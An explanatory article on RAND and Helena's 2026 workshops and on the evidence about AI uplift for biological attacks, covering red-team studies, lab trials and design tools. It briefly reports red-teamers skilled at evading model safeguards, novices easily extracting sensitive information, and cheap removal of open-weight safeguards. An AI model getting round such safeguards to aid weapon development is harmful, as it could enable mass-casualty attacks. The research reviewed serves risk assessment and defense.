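# The RAND and Helena report on resilience against AI-enabled biological threats (October 2026)

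## What did RAND and Helena publish, and what threat is it about?

*Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* is a set of conference proceedings that RAND, a nonprofit American research institution, published in October 2026. It reports on a one-day workshop that RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology and the nonprofit Helena held in Washington, D.C., on May 7, 2026. Fifteen specialists in security, health, AI and foreign policy considered mitigations, which are technical, legal or organizational measures meant to make a biological attack less likely or less harmful. The mitigations had already been proposed, and the specialists' task was to turn each one into an implementation plan that states who must do what, with which resources, and how to tell whether it worked.

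### Two documents with one title

The mitigations came from an earlier workshop, which RAND and Helena held in Washington on January 14 and 15, 2026. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published on May 20, summarizes that workshop. RAND gave the proceedings of the May workshop the same main title, so anyone searching for one document is likely to find the other. Below, "the first proceedings" refers to the document on the January workshop (catalog number CFA4954-1), and "the second proceedings" refers to the one on the May workshop (CFA4954-2).

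The numbering hides an overlap in time. The second workshop took place thirteen days before the first proceedings came out, so the public could read about the mitigations only after another group had spent a day planning how to carry them out. Nor do the documents divide cleanly into ideas and plans. The first proceedings already contain preliminary roadmaps, with responsibilities for the parties involved and notes on dependencies, trade-offs and ways in which a measure could fail. RAND's summary of the second proceedings adds metrics for success, the resources each measure needs and the policy levers that could set it in motion. (RAND published a summary with each document, and the account of their contents here rests on those summaries.)

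Both documents record discussions in which invited experts gave their views on what was worth doing and what it would require. Evidence about how serious the threat is has to come from other work.

On August 18, between the two proceedings, RAND (2026) announced a third publication that is easy to confuse with them. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* is a research report that proposes nine mitigations of its own. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, heads RAND's work on AI and biology, and she and three of her coauthors also wrote the first proceedings. RAND's announcement does not attribute the nine mitigations to the workshops, so they should not be read as the workshops' results. But the strategy and Guerra's interviews about it explain the threat in more detail than the workshop summaries do.

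### Dual use and two kinds of AI model

Biology is a dual-use field, meaning that the same knowledge and tools can be used for good or harm. Guerra gave two examples in an episode of the podcast *Policy Minded* that RAND (2026) released on October 22. A model that reasons well about biological systems can support research, diagnostics and teaching, but the same reasoning could help someone design something harmful. AI "co-scientists", which help plan and carry out laboratory work, could make science more efficient and easier to reproduce, but also lower the barriers to dangerous experiments.

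Both uses rely on the same capability and differ only in who is using it and why, so blunt restrictions can hinder beneficial work too. In an August 2026 report, Harvard's Belfer Center warned of national security risks both from overly broad regulation, which could slow American biomedical and AI innovation, and from weak regulation, which could permit catastrophic misuse.

The models come in two main kinds. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text. They answer questions and can also work as AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks. Biological design tools learn from biological data and predict or design proteins, genes or other molecules. Guerra sums up these tools as producing DNA and RNA sequences instead of text. That is true of some, but her example, AlphaFold, is best known for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

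In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance across the process of engineering a pathogen. It also says that design tools can predict how a genetic change will affect an organism and can help engineer molecules that never existed in nature. Roughly speaking, language models instead help a person do what others already know how to do.

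The division is not strict. In an October interview with RAND, Guerra raised the possibility that a general model could help someone use the right specialized tools. The need for expertise to run a design tool would then offer less protection than it seems to.

### Uplift, circumvention and novelty

Guerra sorts the risks from combining AI and biology into three kinds. One is "bioweapons uplift," her name for AI lowering the barriers to obtaining a biological weapon. In this field, uplift means how much more someone can do with AI than with other available resources, such as the internet. A chatbot that repeats what a textbook already explains may give its user very little uplift, even if the text it produces is alarming.

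"Biosecurity circumvention" is narrower and means using AI to get past the controls that keep dangerous materials from people who would misuse them. One such control is synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA or RNA to order check the order and the customer before shipping.

"Bioweapons novelty" concerns biological designs that do not occur in nature. Guerra connects it to the history of pandemics, the worst of which spread as they did partly because the people exposed had no immunity. The podcast opens with a recent experiment in which trained AI models designed entirely new viruses that infect bacteria, not humans. The experiment is evidence about novelty but provides little evidence about uplift for beginners, since scientists ran it.

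Researchers have to measure uplift by comparing people who have AI with people who do not, and assess novelty by finding out what a tool can design and whether the design works. A worrying result on one does not settle the other, although headlines about "AI bioweapons" tend to conflate them.

RAND's publications also differ in the size of the event they fear. The August strategy concentrates on events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, which Guerra says killed about 7 million people by confirmed count. Ten times that is 70 million deaths, within the range of 50 to 100 million that she gives for the 1918 influenza pandemic. The workshop summaries set no such threshold and refer to AI-enabled biological threats in general, so a mitigation from the workshops could be worth having even if it did nothing about the worst case.

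### From intention to release

Helena's project page, *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, describes a future in which anyone with a high school education and an internet connection could manipulate the building blocks of life. The internet connection would give them information, but Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway.

Biosecurity analysts often describe that pathway as a chain of steps. Someone forms an intention to cause harm, makes a plan, obtains materials, makes a biological agent (the organism or toxin that does the damage), tests it, turns it into a usable weapon and releases it. Guerra finds technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. Technical barriers involve skill and knowledge, while operational ones are roughly the practical problems of money, premises, suppliers and secrecy. Motivation can be a barrier because an attacker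 has to want to carry out the attack and keep wanting to. Guerra considers it an open question whether a model could push a person toward harm.

Information alone does not produce a weapon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person who already intends harm has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at each of four steps: planning, obtaining materials, making and testing the weapon, and releasing it. The chance of completing all four is about 6 percent. If an AI model made the planning certain to succeed and changed nothing else, that chance would double to 12.5 percent, and the other three steps would still stop most attempts. Modest help at every step can matter more than perfect help with one. If the model instead raised the chance of success at each step from 50 to 70 percent, the overall chance would be about 24 percent.

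Because the odds at each step multiply, a mitigation that halves the odds at any step also halves the odds of the whole attempt. This is the reasoning behind defense in depth, which layers several imperfect mitigations so that one can catch what another misses. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, a reprint of RAND's summary of the August strategy, describes the aim as adding friction at the main milestones between the first idea and a finished weapon.

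The steps in a real attack are less independent than those in the example. A person skilled enough to manage one step is more likely to manage the next, and a well-funded program can try again after a failure. RAND's strategy therefore separates attackers by their means. Cutting off materials or information may be enough to stop an individual with few resources. Such controls may not stop a state program, so against states the strategy relies more on deterrence, by raising the cost of an attack and the odds of getting caught.

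How much AI changes the chain depends on which parts are difficult. The Pandora Report's *Biodefense Goes Local, H5N1 Hits Mink Farms, and AI Reshapes Bioweapons Risk* (2026) recounts biodefense scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that threat assessments often overestimate how far AI and other new technologies lower the barriers. In her view, they give too little weight to tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and can seldom fully write down. They also neglect the work of joining the stages together, which takes a stable organization. If she is right, someone could get correct answers to every question from a model and still fail in the lab.

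Tacit knowledge may be only part of the explanation, though. In a laboratory study with novices, advice from the language models was often wrong, according to an analysis by RAND and the research group SecureBio listed by Homeland Security Newswire. Better models could remove that obstacle, so it is less safe to rely on.

A chain that starts with intention also leaves out accidents. Attal-Juncqua and colleagues introduce their subject as the risk that people could misuse AI "intentionally or inadvertently", and Guerra includes accidental laboratory leaks among the possible sources of a future pandemic. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) says that accidental releases are already a serious vulnerability and that AI is expanding what biological researchers can do. An accident can begin in the middle of the chain, when a legitimate scientist makes or tests something, so a mitigation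 that looks for suspicious customers or malicious questions would not detect it.

The first proceedings also use "risk chain" more loosely than the step-by-step account does. The components the January teams worked on included the capabilities of AI models, weaknesses in critical infrastructure and supply chains, and gaps in governance. These are places where protection can fail, and one of them can affect several steps. For instance, a gap in governance might leave both a model and a supplier of materials without rules.

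### How wide "resilience" is

Resilience ordinarily means the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In biology, that would suggest hospitals, vaccines and supplies, which matter once an outbreak has begun. Some writers on biosecurity use the word this way, and some use it in two ways at once. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) uses it for its whole framework for balancing the opportunities and risks of the new biology. It also has a chapter on resilience, separate from its treatment of response, which opens by describing how resilience and response depend on each other.

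In the title of the two proceedings, "resilience" is best read as the ability to prevent, detect, withstand and recover from a biological threat. RAND's summaries do not define the term, but they seem to use it in this broad sense. The workshops were called "From Risk to Resilience", and much of what the January teams considered, such as model capabilities and supply chains, affects whether an attack can happen at all.

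Defining resilience broadly enough to include prevention makes success harder to judge. A health agency can measure how quickly it detects an outbreak or delivers a vaccine, but a year without an attack does not show that prevention worked, since nobody may have tried to carry one out.

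## Who took part in the workshops, and what can such workshops show?

RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, a research group inside a large policy institution, organized the workshops with Helena, a private organization that picks global problems and sets up projects to address them. Both had worked on biological risk before 2026, which helps explain what they asked participants to do.

### RAND's center

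RAND formed the center on October 1, 2025, by merging two older ones. The Technology and Security Policy Center had studied how dual-use technologies such as AI change the competition between countries and the threats those countries face, and the Meselson Center had worked on reducing biological risks. AI-enabled biology spans both fields, and RAND now lists it among the merged center's research areas, along with the security of AI systems and society's ability to withstand an outbreak. The center also runs Canary, a joint initiative with the AI evaluation group METR that assesses the risks of advanced models.

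RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with the center's director, Sella Nevo, describes the center's two purposes as providing evidence and shaping policy. Guerra has done both kinds of work. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the podcast episode on the August strategy, she describes training as a cancer biologist and taking a government job about six months before the COVID-19 pandemic. Later, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, she built up the federal government's capacity to test AI models for national security vulnerabilities.

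Government agencies, universities and other nonprofits sponsor most of RAND's research, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. The Technology and Security Policy Center relies more on donors, who support much of the work it starts on its own initiative. Open Philanthropy, a funder that counts advanced AI among its main concerns, gave RAND $6 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who allocated it to the center. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also recommended one of the gifts behind the August strategy, as RAND's *AI and Biosecurity* (2026) discloses. RAND states there that donors have no influence over its findings, but donors do affect which questions a center has the money to study. Some of the money for studying whether AI poses a serious biological risk comes from people who think it might, which may matter to readers who doubt it.

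### Helena, DEEP VZN and the Bellagio meeting

Henry Elkus and Zachary Bohn founded Helena in 2015. Helena's *First Principles* explains that the organization runs each project separately, some as charity and some as business. Helena Group Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the charitable projects, and Helena Special Investments, a privately owned company, runs the rest and seeks attractive returns for investors. Helena's members don't apply or pay a fee, and they propose projects and sometimes lead or fund them. Helena classes its biosecurity work as nonprofit. The for-profit arm would matter if one of its investments stood to gain from a mitigation, but RAND's summaries of the workshops mention no such investment.

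Helena came to AI and biology through a dispute about wildlife viruses. In October 2021 the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) launched Discovery & Exploration of Emerging Pathogens – Viral Zoonoses (DEEP VZN), a $125 million program meant to find viruses with pandemic potential before they spread from animals to people. According to Helena, USAID planned to collect tens of thousands of wildlife specimens in Africa, Asia and Latin America, characterize up to 12,000 new viruses and publish their genetic sequences. Helena learned of the program in 2022 and objected that AI was making such sequences easier to misuse. It also worried that collecting and processing the samples could release a virus.

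Supporters and opponents of DEEP VZN, a USAID virus monitoring program, both believed they were preventing pandemics. A catalog of unknown viruses could help health agencies prepare for an outbreak, but it could also give an attacker ideas. Nobody could compare the benefits with the risks in practice, because USAID canceled the program before field work began. Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled* reported that the program had been allotted only about a tenth of its promised funding by then.

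It is hard to tell how much Helena contributed to that decision, because it describes itself as part of a broader coalition and others had acted first. BMJ Group, summarizing an investigation by the journalist David Willman, reported that two White House officials had privately advised USAID's administrator to close the program in December 2021. One was Matheny, who later became RAND's president, so he and Helena had taken the same side, although RAND itself was not a party to the dispute. USAID told Senate aides in July 2023 that it was shutting the program down. Its stated reasons, neither of which mentions AI, were the "relative risks and impact" of its programs and, in Helena's account, a change in its health security priorities.

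In January 2023 Helena widened its inquiry with a six-month review of biological risks, consulting nearly 100 experts. It also brought senior people from industry, government, think tanks and universities to the Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center in Italy for two and a half days. Mark Dybul, a physician and Helena member, then wrote the *Biosecurity in the Age of AI Chairperson's Statement* with input from the attendees.

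Helena lists six main recommendations from the statement:

- Governments should set up public-private task forces on AI, with technical working groups under them and with funding and structures that protect them from undue influence.
- They should make synthesis screening mandatory, and find ways to cover benchtop machines that let people make DNA themselves.
- Developers, funders and governments should put safeguards on language models and biological design tools, possibly including checks on who may use the most powerful ones.
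- Governments should tighten oversight of research on enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential.
- Funders and international organizations should extend biosafety and biosecurity norms to AI-enabled biology.
- Governments should invest in early warning, response and accountability.

Helena arrived at the 2026 workshops with a list of measures it already favored. The statement mostly covers what governments and companies should do. It is less specific about who would do it, which the second workshop was meant to address. Helena says the statement and related discussions influenced Senate testimony and U.S. executive orders on AI. Other groups were pressing for similar measures at the time, so the statement's effect is difficult to isolate.

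Many Bellagio participants held government posts and spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who said it. The rule helps officials speak more freely, but it also prevents readers from checking whether a claim came from someone who knew the subject. Helena partly made up for this by publishing the names of experts who endorsed the report.

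### The January and May groups

Twenty-two people attended the two-day January workshop. Attal-Juncqua and colleagues describe them as AI researchers, biotechnology and industry leaders, biosecurity experts, ethicists and "systems thinkers", a loose term for people who study how the parts of a complicated system affect each other. The organizers divided them into small teams, assigned the teams different parts of the risk chain, and asked each team to develop mitigations likely to have a large effect.

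Small teams let everyone speak and make it hard to talk only in generalities, but their conclusions can depend heavily on who happens to be on each team. If there were five teams, each would have had four or five members, perhaps only one of whom had ever worked for a company that makes DNA. The team might drop a screening measure because that person thought it was impractical, but could have kept it if a different guest had taken part.

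In May the group was smaller and more uniform. RAND attaches the word "policy" to every field of expertise it lists for the 15 members. Having a second group assess the January results and plan from them has an obvious advantage. People who did not invent a measure have less reason to defend it, and policy specialists are more likely to know which agency has the authority to act. (RAND does not say whether anyone attended both workshops.)

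RAND's description of the May group mentions no AI developers or biotechnology companies, though some of its 15 members may have had experience in those industries. Companies would have to carry out many of the measures discussed in this field, including screening DNA orders and restricting access to models. A policy specialist can identify a law that would require screening, but a manager at a DNA company is better placed to estimate how many legitimate orders it would delay. The May plans are therefore probably more reliable on what government can do than on how much the measures would burden industry.

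The May group also began with a list of the January teams' proposals. It could improve or reject them, but its task gave it less reason to look for anything those teams had missed.

RAND's summaries do not explain how the organizers chose the guests, whether the guests spoke under an attribution rule, or who paid for the meetings, all of which would help a reader judge the results. They also don't mention any vote or ranking. The first proceedings call the January output a "diverse portfolio", which suggests that the teams collected options without choosing among them. Without a count, readers cannot tell whether nearly everyone supported a mitigation or only one team did.

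The record also comes from the organizers. The first proceedings have nine authors, who include RAND researchers as well as Helena's health security director, Evan Davison Kotler (Helena, *Evan Davison Kotler*), and its biosecurity research lead, Tyler Burns (Helena, *Tyler Burns*). This is normal for conference proceedings, but it means that the people who set the questions also decided which answers to emphasize.

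### What a workshop can find out

Expert workshops are good for collecting options, particularly ones that nobody has written down. Researchers can gather published proposals without a workshop, as Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) did in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*. They took mitigations from earlier reports, arranged them by the steps in creating an AI-enabled biological threat, and prioritized seven. Readers can trace each idea to its source, which they cannot do with a remark made in a closed meeting. But a literature review will miss what practitioners know but have had no reason to publish, such as why an earlier attempt at a measure failed.

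Putting different professions together also shows what a measure depends on. For example, an AI company might offer to report suspicious users, and a former official might point out that no agency has the staff to investigate the reports. Either might have missed part of the problem alone. This is probably the best argument for the RAND and Helena design, in which both groups were asked to say what each measure relied on.

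A workshop cannot measure how well a mitigation works. If all 22 participants in January had agreed that synthesis screening would stop half of all would-be attackers, the result would still be 22 opinions. Measuring it would require something like sending test orders to DNA companies and counting how many they caught. Even that would not show how many real attackers would give up after a refusal.

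The Federation of American Scientists held a similar roundtable in June 2025. FAS (2026) reports that its participants saw no easy way to quantify uplift, because biological data are uncertain and laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge. Many were still confident that meaningful risk reduction was already possible, and they converged on layered defenses. These views are compatible, since there can be good reasons to build defenses even when the size of the threat is unknown. But the participants' agreement only shows what specialists would do under uncertainty, and doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

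The choice of participants can affect how a workshop explains a threat as well as which remedies it proposes. In March 2026 the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory held a biosecurity workshop that included people from the military as well as from policy, academic and technical fields. CGSR (2026) reports the view that there is no good explanation for the near-total absence of biological attacks. The group thought technical barriers seemed low and suggested that attackers might find other weapons more promising. RAND's account of the threat starts from the premise that barriers have kept most attackers out and that AI is now lowering them. If the Livermore group is right, making the technical steps harder might achieve less than RAND expects, and attackers' motives would deserve more attention. A workshop that asks participants for mitigations along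 the risk chain is unlikely to settle which account is correct.

### The Paris workshop of February 2025

RAND had tried a different format a year earlier. On February 11, 2025, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, held a workshop alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) describes the participants as policymakers, technical experts and others from the public and private sectors of advanced industrial economies. A RAND web page about the event, with the same title, gives their number as about 25. They answered questionnaires beforehand and then discussed risk thresholds and mitigations, research priorities, and ways of working together.

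The questionnaires are the most useful difference. People in a meeting tend to adjust their views to those of whoever speaks first or is most senior. Asking for their views in advance gives the organizers a record of what each person thought before the discussion. In the 1950s, RAND researchers developed a more thorough version, the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. RAND's summaries of the 2026 workshops mention neither questionnaires nor anonymous rounds.

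The Paris results, however, were much less specific. Participants proposed eight actions, including flexible "coalitions of the willing", common international safety standards and clearer communication about risk. Few people would object to any of these, but it is hard to say who should start on them. In 2026, participants had more time and were asked to specify responsibilities, resources and measures of success, so their results should be easier to act on and to find fault with.

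Participants in Paris favored "if–then" frameworks, which tie a measurable warning sign to a response agreed in advance. For example, a developer might commit to restricting access to a model if it passed a certain test of biological skill. Participants wanted these rules because fully calculating the risk may be impractical. A workshop can propose such a rule, but someone still has to build the test and show that passing it is evidence of real-world danger.

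Aurelia Attal-Juncqua co-wrote the Paris report, the first proceedings, the paper by Dettman and colleagues and the August strategy. Such overlap is unsurprising in a small field, but if all four documents support a mitigation, that should not count as four independent endorsements. Support from a group with other organizers, such as the one FAS convened, is stronger evidence, provided that those organizers did not invite the same people.

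## How strong is the evidence that AI raises the risk of a biological attack?

AI models clearly help people answer difficult biology questions and write better plans. It is much less certain that they help people do the laboratory work, and most of the evidence on this comes from one trial of 2025 models. RAND ran one of the first controlled studies of whether AI raises the risk of a biological attack, two years before its workshops with Helena.

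### RAND's 2024 red-team study

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of researchers to play malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, and plan a biological attack. Twelve teams of three worked on four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while two others also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks and could spend at most 80 hours per person. Four experts in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

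The main measure, viability, was the geometric mean of a plan's biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). This gives the lower score more influence than a simple average does. One team scored 4.5 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability was 2.37, compared with a simple average of almost 2.9.

Plans written without AI scored 3.52 on average, and those written with it scored 3.30. Chance alone would often produce a difference at least that large (p = 0.64). The experts judged none of the plans good enough to act on.

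With only four internet-only teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. An extra team of people skilled at getting past models' safeguards earned the highest score, 5.24, although fewer experts graded its plan and those experts skipped the final round of discussion. Judging by its chat logs, the team seems to have succeeded in biology because it read published papers carefully, not because of the model. Two other extra teams, whose members knew little about biology or AI, scored 2.12 and 1.25 despite having a model. One of the two models also refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to internet searches, so the study measured that model's safeguards along with its knowledge.

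RAND announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a nonstate group. Walsh (2024) objected that this may overstate the result, since the teams in the study only wrote plans. OpenAI had found a similar result in a study of 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain in accuracy over the internet alone, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

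Mouton and colleagues expected models to improve and warned that the risk could change. Models then improved quickly. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that year, it added stricter safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best models would help people with a basic science education develop biological weapons. The 2024 result still fairly describes the models of 2023 but offers little reassurance about current ones.

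### Test scores and written plans

The troubleshooting questions came from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) with 322 questions about why experiments go wrong and how to fix them. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts who took portions of it averaged 22 percent, while recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent. Novices using older models scored 28 percent.

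The novices' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, with science or engineering backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one coding task each, either with AI or with only the internet. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. On three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' relative performance. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models'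 safeguards.

Writing a plan is harder than answering a question with a correct answer, because a plan requires many answers that fit together. In its July 2026 update, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense reports that controlled trials have also tested planning, and that people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had an advanced AI model. The commission does not name the trials, but the closest match is a series that Anthropic ran on its Claude models in 2025.

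In those trials, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to protect Claude Opus 4 more strictly. But with groups that small, one or two unusually able people could shift the average.

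Anthropic's later trials are more informative because they count the errors that would make a plan fail. The system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defense, had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for making a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

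The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and their procedures were significantly better than those of the six who had only the internet. But none of their procedures was complete, and even the best had two critical failures. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. The model averaged 4.0 when working alone, so the biologists added little.

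The commission also says that a gap closed "in mere months" from one generation of models to the next. But in Anthropic's results, participants using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, while those using its successor, Opus 4.6, averaged more, at 6.6. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the Opus 4.6 group over three, which may explain some of the difference. With only ten people in each group, the averages could also differ by chance.

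To test Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had five teams of three plan a catastrophic biological attack. The teams reported that the model gave moderate to high uplift at most steps and helped least with acquiring and producing an agent. Every plan had critical gaps when examined closely. The teams' reports of uplift are weak evidence because people who lack the knowledge to do a task may also be unable to tell whether a confident answer is right.

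A defensive exercise gave stronger evidence. Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using AI and asked them to work out how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease or closely related work, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with five teams for Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Together the exercises suggest that AI can make up for much of what a trained biologist lacks in specialist knowledge, at least in planning, but they provide no evidence that it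 can make up for a lack of biology training.

Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with a basic technical education produce a known type of weapon, so it treats the model as though it could. It concludes that the model cannot replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new type. Anthropic is judging its own product, but its cautious assumption commits it to safeguards that restrict how customers can use the model.

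By contrast, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller test in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either Beam, the company's model, or Kimi K3, a rival. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material uplift, but the test does not support that conclusion because every participant used a model. It could show whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3, but not whether either helps more than the internet alone. The sample was also small and included one extreme result, and Reflection says the study is not statistically significant.

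Experts who test chatbots for AI companies have also told the *New York Times* about alarming conversations, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said one chatbot gave him steps he had not thought to ask about. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable harm in practice. The conversations show that safeguards sometimes fail, but they had no comparison group, so they do not measure how much a chatbot adds to what someone could do without one.

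### In the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of practical work. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

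Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but not AI. On individual tasks, the AI group usually did somewhat better. In that group, 69 percent succeeded in growing cells, against 55 percent of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the work, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

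The trial's evidence against uplift is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. Before the trial, the researchers had assumed that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. The trial therefore makes a very large effect from those models unlikely, but it is consistent with either a moderate effect or none.

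It also provides a check on expert opinion. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 47 specialists in biosecurity or virology and 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The forecasters overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them. Workshops such as RAND and Helena's rely on the same kind of judgment.

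Hong and colleagues suggested several reasons why strong models might have helped so little. Novices may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Some work is easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and the AI group came to think less of the AI's help over the eight weeks.

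SecureBio and RAND then reviewed the trial's notebooks and chat transcripts to find out how often participants failed because of errors by the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle, because it counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly and only 12 of them (21 percent) went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a method that could work, and measured against that group, the success rate for the hands-on part rises to 41 percent.

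Choosing the pieces is a computing problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that 2025 models made. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Their prediction is reasonable, but they based it on old records and did not test new novices in a laboratory. Even with correct materials and methods, 17 of the 29 failed. The people who chose correctly may also have been more capable than the rest, in which case the 41 percent success rate is too high for a typical novice.

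### Biological design tools

Researchers have mostly studied what biological design tools can make, and seldom how much they help an amateur. RAND Europe rated 57 such tools in an index of their potential for misuse. It put 13 in the highest category, Red, and 15 in the next, Amber. The index can help a government decide which tools to examine first, but it does not show how many people have the skill to use a Red tool, or whether their designs would work.

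The AI-designed viruses discussed on RAND's podcast are better evidence of what such tools can achieve. SFist reports that the Stanford researcher Brian Hie used an AI system called Evo to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. Hie says newer versions can generate proteins that might help fight cancer, but could also create new toxins. The experiment shows that AI can design a working virus that evolution did not produce, but not that the same approach would work for a virus that infects people, which would have to cope with the human immune system and spread between people. Researchers can test a virus on bacteria quickly and safely, while an attacker would have no comparable way to test whether a human virus spread as intended.

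General-purpose models are starting to do this kind of design too. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins, with specialized models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, about 11 percent of the designs bound their targets, meaning that they attached to the molecules they were designed for, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*. Binding is an early step in making a medicine. It would also be only an early step in making a toxin, which somebody would still have to produce and deliver, and which would then have to do damage inside a body.

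An 11 percent success rate is less of an obstacle for users who can test the model's designs. If each design had an independent 11 percent chance of working, a laboratory that tested 20 of them would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that worked. Someone who could not run the tests would not know which of the 20 proteins to pick. So for now, AI design probably helps people who already have a laboratory more than it helps beginners. Anthropic found a similar level of skill in Mythos 5, which matched top human performers at designing RNA sequences. Anthropic describes that skill as necessary but not sufficient for designing novel biological sequences.

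Access to these abilities is also hard to limit once a model's weights are public. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and RAND has found that people can cheaply remove its safeguards.

### The case for doubt

In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera accepts that AI models help with research and planning, but argues that most of the later steps are physical, specific to the organism and dependent on skill that takes years to acquire. Because the chances of success at each step multiply, she expects that an unskilled person's overall chance would still be very low even with help on a few steps.

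SecureBio's scientists think this gives too much weight to practical skill. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, which makes inexperience a poor thing to rely on for security. (Nelly Mak also worked on the reanalysis of the Active Site trial, so the two pieces are not independent.)

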